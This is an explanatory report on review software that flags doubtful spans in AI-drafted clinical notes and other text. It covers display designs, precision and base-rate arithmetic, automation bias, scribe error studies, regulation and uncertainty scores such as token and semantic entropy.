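# Showing human reviewers which parts of an AI's text to doubt

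## The four display designs and the ways human review fails

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write first drafts of clinical notes, translations, program code and research summaries. Where mistakes matter, a person reads and approves the draft before anyone acts on it. Designers of review software try to help this person by showing in the draft which parts to doubt. They combine machine-learning methods for estimating where a model has gone wrong with research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Human-factors researchers have long studied how operators respond to alarms.

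Suppose a doctor must sign a two-page discharge summary that a model wrote from the patient's record. The text is fluent and almost all of it is right, but one line lists 15 mg of methotrexate daily instead of the 15 mg weekly in the record. A patient who followed it would take seven times the intended amount. The line looks no different from the correct ones. The doctor could find the error by checking every statement against the record, but that would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save. Trusting the draft is risky too. In a search experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), accuracy fell to 47% when the AI erred, compared with 93% with ordinary search.

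### Tokens, spans and claims

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "uncertainty", which a model may produce as "un", "certain" and "ty". A span is a stretch of text, from one word to a sentence, that software can mark separately. A claim is one statement that someone can check as true or false. In the discharge summary, the faulty word is "daily", the claim is that the patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate every day, and the span to mark could be the word, the dose or the whole sentence.

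The methotrexate line is a contradicted claim because it conflicts with the source it should be based on. If the summary mentioned a penicillin allergy and the record contained no evidence for or against one, that would be an unsupported claim. An omission is something the text should include but doesn't, such as a blood test the patient needs next week.

Many systems attach a single confidence score to an entire answer. This is enough for a system that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", since it outputs one label. But a discharge summary may contain sixty claims. If each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole draft is free of error is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. That score is alarmingly low for a very good draft, and it falls further as the draft gets longer, but it doesn't show the doctor which line to check. Villavicencio and colleagues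 make a similar point about medical answers, where a model may have high confidence in the general facts and low confidence in one detail about listeria within the same response.

### Four designs

Highlighting marks only the suspect spans, in one or a few categories, and leaves the rest of the page plain. Each mark is a flag, meaning any visible sign that a span may be wrong. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a short page of design guidance, shows a version that highlights tokens the model gave a low probability. The doctor would see a coloured band over "15 mg daily" and check the record to see whether it is right. The display doesn't help the doctor decide how carefully to read the unmarked text.

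Confidence shading colours each part of the text according to a graded uncertainty score. In Villavicencio and colleagues' word-level interface, a darker red background means higher uncertainty, and the reader can hover over a word to see its exact value. The reader can also set a threshold so that the display emphasises only words with uncertainty above it, which makes it similar to plain highlighting. Shading leaves more of the judgement to the reviewer, who must decide how dark a colour justifies opening the record.

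Both of these designs need a score for every span. Some scores come from the model's probabilities, such as token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. Others come from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict, for example, whether a claim is false.

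A source link is a citation on a claim that opens the passage the claim is supposedly based on. It can work without any score. If the doctor clicked the methotrexate line, the medication list would open and the doctor would read "weekly". The link makes checking quick, but the doctor still has to choose which links to open and read the passages. The doctor also has to judge whether each passage supports the claim, because a false claim can link to a genuine passage.

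A forced check, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is a step the reviewer must take before accepting the text. The software might keep the signature button locked until the doctor has typed in each dose from the record. The reviewer can't skip the check, so every draft takes longer to review, including those without errors. Designers can combine forced checks with the other approaches, for example by requiring a check only for flagged claims.

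### Measuring the flags

To judge a set of flags, a tester needs to know which claims are wrong. One way to know is to plant mistakes in the text, called seeded errors. Every claim then falls into one of four groups. The invented counts below are for a batch of drafts with 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Hit: 40 | False alarm: 95 |
| No flag | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 855 |

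Recall is the share of wrong claims that get a flag, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that fall on wrong claims, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that get a flag, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

A false-positive rate of 10% sounds tolerable, and yet seven in ten of these flags are mistaken. The reason is that correct claims outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so that even a small fraction of them produces a lot of flags. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

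precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

With the same detector and a base rate of 1%, precision drops to about 7%. A better drafting model therefore makes the flags on its text less trustworthy, unless the detector also improves. For the same reason, precision measured on one kind of document is a poor guide to precision on another kind where errors are rarer.

The scores behind the flags are well calibrated if the stated probabilities of error match the error rates that testers observe. For example, if the software gives each of 200 claims a 20% chance of error, about 40 of them should turn out to be wrong. Badly calibrated scores can still rank the claims in the right order, as when every stated probability is double the true one. Highlighting can still work with such scores, because the designer can find a good cut-off by testing. Shading with a visible percentage is more likely to mislead,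 because a reader may well believe the number.

### How reviewers respond

All of these figures describe the software. The flag on the methotrexate line counts as a hit even if the doctor clicks it away.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a doctor signs the summary with the mistaken daily dose. Many such cases stem from automation bias, the wider tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves against other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. The flags in a marked-up draft are automated output too, so a doctor may believe a wrong line because the model wrote it, or change a correct line because it is flagged.

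Alarm fatigue works in the other direction, with people responding less to a warning after many false or trivial ones. With the counts in the table, a reviewer sees more than two false alarms for every hit, and may dismiss the flag on the methotrexate as quickly as the ones before it.

Warnings also create two separate habits, acting when a warning appears and relaxing when none does. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2001) found signs of this difference in an experiment with students. The students had to detect visual signals in a task that resembled running a simulated production process, helped by a warning indicator that was either on or off. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it was to the information the students were judging. The students only partly adjusted to the warning's validity and kept responding to invalid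 warnings until the end of the experiment. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when they were merged with the information being judged.

That last result matters for highlighting, which puts the warning directly on the doubtful words. A bad flag there may be harder to disregard than the same flag in a side panel. But students watching a simulated process differ considerably from doctors reading prose, so the result is more a reason to test where flags are placed than evidence about placement.

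Three years later, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) set out the distinction in full, in the terms human-factors researchers still use. Compliance is how an operator responds to a warning, while reliance is how they respond to its absence, taking no precautions because the system has given no warning. Reliance is easily confused with over-reliance, which means accepting any wrong AI output, with or without a warning system.

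How readily a doctor acts on a flag should depend on the flag's precision, which is 30% in the table, while how carefully the doctor checks unflagged text should depend on how much of that text is correct. In the table, 10 of the 865 unflagged claims are wrong, about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all claims, so it is reasonable to check unflagged text somewhat less carefully.

But suppose the doctor reads only the flagged claims. The doctor can then find no more errors than the detector flags. Say the doctor would catch 60% of errors without flags, or 30 of the 50. If the detector has 80% recall and the doctor checks every flag properly, the doctor catches 40. At 50% recall, the doctor would catch only 25, fewer than without the software. A detector can therefore do harm even when the doctor checks every flag carefully, and a trial that looks only at flagged claims would miss that harm. Microsoft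 warns more generally that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises product teams to test them in context with the system's actual users.

### Guessing in current models

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that better models are unlikely to make all this unnecessary, at least for facts that a model has to recall from training. The tests come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

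The company uses these grades to calculate what it calls the hallucination rate, which this report calls the guessing rate. This is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Jackson and colleagues also call this calibration, using the word more loosely than in the statistical sense above.

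The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other four come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
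| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

Guessing rates vary widely between models, and newer releases do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher guessing rate than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but its guessing rate is almost three times as high.

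A rate of 59% means that 59% of the answers that were not fully correct were wrong, not 59% of all answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, ranks first on the leaderboard for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12 in every 100 answers are wrong. That is 12 of the 21 that were not fully correct, a guessing rate of roughly 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets 58 in 100 right and between 4 and 5 wrong. Fable 5.2 therefore answers far more questions correctly, but it also leaves the reader with more than twice as many false answers to find.

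Wrong answers matter more to a reviewer than abstentions, because a reviewer can see an "I don't know" but a wrong guess looks like any other answer. Omissions also remain a problem, because a highlighter has no words to mark where a fact is missing. In a separate test of questions about software, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts.

None of these rates can serve as the base rate for a discharge summary. The questions are deliberately hard, and the model answers them from memory, whereas a model that drafts a clinical note is given the patient's record. To estimate how many claims in its own notes are wrong, a hospital would have to check a sample of those claims against the records.

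## Listing the errors the reviewer must catch

Checking a sample of drafts against their sources gives a hospital both a base rate and a list of the errors reviewers will meet. Most later design decisions depend on that list. For each kind of error, it should record how often the error occurs, how much harm it could do if left uncorrected, and whether the reviewer has a source to check it against. For example, a hospital needs a different display if most of the errors are wrong doses than if most are missing test results.

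### What a mark can show

Marks work best on claims that the record contradicts, because the doctor can compare the two passages and often settle the matter in seconds. An unsupported claim can also be marked, but there is no passage in the record to compare it with. If the AI's text mentions a penicillin allergy without support, the doctor has to search the whole record or ask the patient to check it.

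Misplaced emphasis is harder to mark. The facts are right but the draft gives them the wrong weight, for example by stating a suspected diagnosis as settled, or by mentioning a new kidney problem in half a sentence after a paragraph on old complaints. A highlighter can mark the over-confident phrase, but the kidney problem is correct as written, and a flag on it would send the doctor looking for a mistake that isn't there. A highlighter can't mark omissions, but a designer can list the suspected gaps in a separate panel.

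| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer has to do | Can a mark on the text show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | "Daily" where the record has "weekly" | Compare two passages | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | An allergy that the record never mentions | Search the whole record | Yes, but with no passage to compare |
| Misplaced emphasis | A suspected diagnosis stated as fact | Judge the weight of the evidence | Sometimes |
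| Omission | A missing follow-up blood test | Read the record and notice the gap | No |

### Error rates in clinical drafts

Much of the evidence on how often these errors occur comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. About 30% of physician practices use them, according to *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025). Unless someone keeps a recording or transcript of the consultation, the doctor can check the note only against memory.

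At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report how the doctors assessed 356 of those drafts, or 4.7%. A short survey asked about four types of error:

- a hallucination, which is inaccurate content that nobody discussed in the visit;
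- an accidental inclusion, which is something people did discuss but the draft recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person;
- an accidental omission, which is information the doctor would have put in the note if writing it without AI;
- bias, which is content or a gap that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

The doctors then rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if it stayed in the note.

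| Type of error | Drafts affected (of 356) | Severity 1–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error but were usually mild. About 11% of them reached severity 4 or 5, compared with 22% of hallucinations. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. There were 23 errors at this level across 19 drafts. A highlighter could in principle mark the 14 that were hallucinations or accidental inclusions, but not the omissions, of which there were at least seven.

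The true rates may well be higher. The doctors judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and nobody compared the drafts with a recording, so the table leaves out any false statement the doctor didn't notice. The doctors were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had asked for. Scribes have also changed since 2024, so the figures are a better guide to what to look for than to current rates.

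The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. They may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to change, since 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so a display designed for one typical reviewer would not suit them all.

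Omissions stood out more clearly when the AI summarised existing records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from 10 doctors on 147 summaries at the University of California, San Diego. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times. One of the five was potentially dangerous because the summary called a narrowed heart valve "moderate" when a cardiologist had recorded it as "severe".

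The tool, already old at the time, ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, which led to 27 further complaints. Current models can read far more, but a larger limit would not necessarily prevent the other omissions, because in many cases the missing fact was in a note that the tool had read. For instance, one summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

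Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be a bigger threat than hallucinations to this kind of summary, and that they are harder to detect. Their data fit the first claim but don't test the second, because they counted the errors that doctors noticed. They also cite an evaluation of 450 notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Those rates are per sentence, while the 11.5% in the Davis pilot is the share of drafts with a hallucination, so they can't be compared directly.

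### Where clinicians make changes

Edits are a cheaper source of information than surveys, because the software already stores the draft and the final note. In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders compared the two versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 713 edited passages by content, and a passage could belong to several categories:

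| Content of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

These are not error rates, because every note in the sample had at least one edit and the coders had no recording to show whether the draft or the edit was right. Some edits corrected a drug name or the side of the body, while others added detail that a specialist wanted or replaced "pain" with "myalgia". A team that treated edits as errors would flag a lot of harmless wording.

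The edits show what misplaced emphasis looks like. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and added "obvious" to a statement that a patient had no disease of the retina or optic nerve. They also moved, shortened and deleted passages, and the coders described these edits but didn't count them. Guo and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians a fixed checking routine that starts with the riskiest details: drug names and doses, tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and how certain a statement sounds. A designer could use the same list to decide which claims to score first.

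### Law, translation and code

Other fields differ mainly in what the reviewer can check the text against. In law, the notorious error is the invented citation. Lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in 2023 the judge fined them $5,000. A search of a legal database shows whether a case exists, so software can do much of this checking before a person reads the draft. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the decision.

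A translation reviewer has the complete source text, usually aligned sentence by sentence, so a skipped sentence shows up as a gap. Translation also has a widely used scheme for grading harm, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which evaluators mark each faulty span and grade it as minor, major or critical. An awkward phrase would be minor, while a lost "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning would be at least major. One common weighting counts a major error as five minor ones.

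Running code exposes some of its errors. A call to a function that doesn't exist, for example, will normally fail when the program reaches it. But code with a wrong discount rule or a missing permission check can run without failing. Tests reveal such errors only if someone thought to write the right test. Otherwise, the reviewer has to compare the code with what the program is supposed to do.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

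The European Union's main rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

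Article 14 regulates how companies design and supply the system, not how a reviewer reads a draft. It doesn't require highlighting, source links or any other particular display. The only fixed checking step is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias.

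None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and the grading of exams. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

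Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many tools that only translate or summarise documents may fall outside both lists.

The American rules start from a different question, whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria for the exemption. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued earlier that month. Under the fourth criterion, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

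To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The agency warns against information overload and advises putting the details most relevant to the decision first. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

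Regulation of AI scribes is less clear. Topaz and colleagues explain that most operate without specific FDA oversight because they often count as administrative tools. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health-care provider groups have since lobbied the agency to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of such devices.

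Liability for mistakes is also in dispute. Kahl and colleagues write that a doctor who acts on a false summary would be liable for it, whereas Topaz and colleagues call liability for AI errors unresolved. A hospital can't assume that using a compliant tool relieves its doctors of the duty to check.

### A letter with 40 claims

Suppose that after a clinic visit, software drafts a letter from a heart specialist to the patient's family doctor. The letter and its numbers are invented, for illustration only. It contains 40 checkable claims, of which 38 are right and two are wrong, and it has one omission:

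- **Contradicted claim:** the letter gives the dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, as 5 mg twice daily, but the record has 2.5 mg twice daily.
- **Unsupported claim:** the letter states that the patient has no history of bleeding, but the record contains no evidence either way.
- **Omission:** the specialist wants a repeat blood test of kidney function in two weeks, and the letter doesn't mention it.

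The statement about bleeding might be true, but it counts as wrong here because the specialist would be signing it without evidence, and bleeding matters for anyone taking a blood thinner.

Two wrong claims in 40 is a base rate of 5%, which makes the arithmetic easy but is probably high. If each affected draft in the Davis pilot had one wrong claim per hallucination or accidental inclusion, and every draft had 40 claims, then 74 of 14,240 claims would be wrong, or about 0.5%. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be far lower. The number of flags in the letter itself depends on the designer's cut-off.

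The missing blood test isn't one of the 40 claims, so it doesn't affect recall or precision. A detector that flagged both wrong claims would have 100% recall, but the family doctor would still not know to order the test.

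## Scoring text with token probabilities, entropy and repeated sampling

Before software can flag the two wrong claims in the specialist's letter, it needs a score for each of the 40 claims. The scores that take the least computation come from the model that wrote the letter. It computes a probability for every token, and a low probability can be a sign of uncertainty. If the interface hides those probabilities, a designer can have the model write the letter several times and look for disagreement between the versions, or prompt it to rate its confidence. All these methods measure the model's confidence in a statement, which can be high even when the statement is false.

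### How a model chooses a token

At each step, the model takes all the text so far, including the patient's record and the part of the letter it has already written. It then computes a number, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

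Suppose the model has to write a dose, and only two tokens have logits high enough to matter, "5" with 6.2 and "50" with 4.0. Then "5" has a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation for the next token.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so at a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely token.

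The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability given everything before it:

log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, computes it in just this way, by applying softmax to the logits and taking the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 becomes −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 becomes −2.30.

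Few reviewers could interpret a log-probability, so Villavicencio and colleagues convert it into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. They average the log-probabilities of the tokens in a word and compute 1 − exp(average). A one-token word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. But averaging can hide doubt about an important token. If the model writes "2.5" as "2", "." and "5", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, "2.5" scores 0.27, while the "2" alone would score 0.6.

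The formula for token entropy covers every possible next token:

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Because it is calculated from the probabilities of all the possible tokens, it doesn't depend on which one the software picks. If the software had picked "50", the log-probability would have been −2.30 instead of −0.11, but the entropy would have been the same.

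### Uncertainty about wording and about fact

The entropy for the dose is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33 nats. Suppose that elsewhere in the letter the model chooses between "start" and "begin", with a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy for that choice is 0.69 nats, about twice that for the dose, even though either word would do and a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. Log-probabilities rank the two choices the same way, with an uncertainty score of 0.1 for "5" and 0.5 for "start".

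A cut-off that flags the dose would therefore flag the synonym too, and a letter contains many more choices of wording than doses. This may be one reason low-probability highlights didn't help the programmers in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (see the section on highlighting).

Errors are harder to catch when the model is confident. The letter's apixaban dose, 5 mg, is wrong, but it is the usual dose, so a model might well give it a high probability. If "5" had a probability of 0.99, the entropy would be 0.06 nats, and software that flagged it would also have to flag almost everything else.

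Training can make this worse. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant and much less so afterwards. Token probabilities in the final text may also miss uncertainty when a model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning has settled on 5 mg, the model only has to copy the figure into the letter, so the probability there can be close to 1 even if the model was uncertain earlier.

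### Discounting the wording

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva et al., 2024) proposes claim-conditioned probability, a score that ignores harmless choices of wording. The score relies on an entailment model, usually a small one, which decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

For each token in a claim, the software takes the most likely alternatives and uses the entailment model to compare each one with what the language model wrote. It adds up the probabilities of the tokens that keep the meaning and divides by the total for those that keep or contradict it, ignoring the rest. It then multiplies the results for all the tokens in the claim and subtracts the product from 1.

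"Start" and "begin" both keep the meaning, so that choice adds no doubt. For the dose, the result is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which leaves a doubt of 0.1, so the dose now ranks above the synonym. The method needs no extra drafts, but the interface has to return the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen token. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests on biographies written by language models, the method separated true from false claims better than the other uncertainty scores they compared.

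*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from 2024, Shifting Attention to Relevance, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. Neither method would catch the apixaban error if the model gave "5" a probability of 0.99.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Another way to ignore wording is to let the model answer several times and compare what the answers mean. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this measure, semantic entropy, in 2023. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

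1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total, to get the group's share p_k.
4. Compute −Σ p_k log p_k over the groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked four times for the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The two Toronto answers form one group, so the three groups hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the answers, and the semantic entropy is 1.04 nats. The capital is Ottawa, so all four answers are wrong and the high score is a useful warning. If the model had answered "Toronto" all four times, the score would have been zero even though every answer was still wrong.

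Semantic entropy groups sampled texts by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so synonyms don't raise the score. Ten sampled letters that differ only in using "start" or "begin" at one point score zero there, while nine containing "5 mg" and one containing "50 mg" score 0.33. But if the model has a 10% chance of writing "50 mg" in each letter, there is a 35% chance that none of ten letters will contain it, and a 7% chance with 25 letters.

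Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy always requires several answers, whereas token entropy can be calculated from one. For ten samples, the model has to generate ten letters. Comparing every pair of them in both directions takes 90 entailment checks, although software can avoid some by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

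Researchers usually report the accuracy of such scores as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

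### Results on newer models

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY found much weaker results. They tested 13 scores on seven sets of questions and four models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For most tests they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. The table shows the AUROC of four of the scores on GPT-5.4.

| Score | Finance and law questions | Reading comprehension | Financial summaries | Handwritten cheques |
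|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Graded similarity | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| CoCoA | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On these four tests, standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing. Its best result on the other three was 0.62. The main cause was that the sampled answers to a question often fell into a single group even when the answer was wrong, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened for 39% of wrong answers on the most favourable set of questions and 99% on the least favourable.

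Some of these groups were probably too broad. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, rather than using an entailment model. One wrong answer in their data differed from the correct one only in giving the year as 2021 instead of 2022, and a similarity measure can easily treat two such answers as the same. The graded score in the table (Von Neumann entropy) uses the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups. It reached 0.75 on the financial summaries, so the answers there did differ in useful ways that the grouping had discarded. On the older GPT-4.1-mini, though, the graded score was only 0.47 on the same test.

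TopK combines token entropy with the variation in average log-probability across sampled answers. GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's probability, so TopK could use only the variation. TopK still did best on three of the four tests in the table, but it often failed when all the samples agreed. In those cases, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer.

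CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about one answer by how much that answer differs, on average, from the other samples. It never scored worse than 0.58 in this table, though it was never the best method. Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong. For example, a model asked how many people sit on a criminal jury can correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Similarly, two samples of a clinic letter might describe a patient's recovery in different but equally good ways.

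The best method varied with the model and the questions, and on every question set the top method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other's. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on the token and sampling scores together. The classifiers came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they need labelled examples of right and wrong answers from the same kind of task.

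Even a method with the table's best AUROC, 0.81, would produce mostly false alarms in a clinic. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, its recall would be about 48% at a false-positive rate of 10%. At the letter's base rate of 5%, about one flag in five would fall on a wrong claim. At the 0.5% estimated from the Davis pilot, about one in 42 would.

### Checking each claim against the samples

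Pawar and colleagues scored whole answers. To flag the apixaban line, the software has to compare the samples with one claim at a time.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) does this for sentences by sampling further versions of the text and checking each sentence of the original against each version. Its most accurate form prompts a language model to judge whether each version supports the sentence, and the score is roughly the share of versions that don't. Manakul and colleagues tested it with 20 samples on biographies that GPT-3 had written. It reached an average precision of 93%, but 73% of the sentences contained an error, so random flags would have had a precision of 73%. That error rate is more than a hundred times the rate estimated for the Davis drafts.

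Semantic entropy can also be calculated for single claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 fresh samples for each prompt. An entailment model classifies each sample as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy over those three groups.

This version has a weakness in a review interface because entropy measures how much the samples disagree with each other, while the doctor needs to know how much they disagree with the draft. Suppose 22 of 25 sampled letters have "5 mg" and three have "50 mg". The entropy is 0.37 nats whether the draft on the doctor's screen has "5 mg", which 22 samples support, or "50 mg", which 22 contradict. A claim that every sample contradicted would score zero, the same as one that every sample supported. The share of samples that fail to support the claim, as in SelfCheckGPT, is 12% for "5 mg" and 88% for "50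 mg".

Checking the letter's 40 claims against 25 samples requires generating 25 extra letters and running 1,000 entailment checks. A small model can run the checks, so generating the letters will probably take more compute.

Sampling can also help with omissions, which token probabilities can't show. If 20 of the 25 letters mentioned a repeat blood test and the draft didn't, the software could list the test as a possible gap in a side panel. That would work only if the model included the test in most of its letters. If the draft and all 25 samples left it out, their agreement could falsely reassure the reviewer.

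### Locating the wrong words

SemEval-2025 Task 3, a research competition also known as Mu-SHROOM, was the largest recent comparison of methods for finding the specific words that are wrong. The 43 teams had to mark the false or unsupported parts of answers that language models had written in 14 languages. Human annotators had marked the same answers, and a character counted as wrong if more than half of them had marked it (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

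The main measure was intersection over union, the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked 20 characters and a system marked 30, with 15 in common, the union is 35 characters and the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, relied only on sampling. They generated 20 answers to each question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and cut the text to be checked into short overlapping windows. For each window, they looked for similar passages in the 20 answers. They then calculated a score from the share of answers that had no similar passage and two measures of how much the similar passages varied. They marked the windows that scored above a cut-off.

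| Language | Sampling | Marking everything |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.366 | 0.349 |
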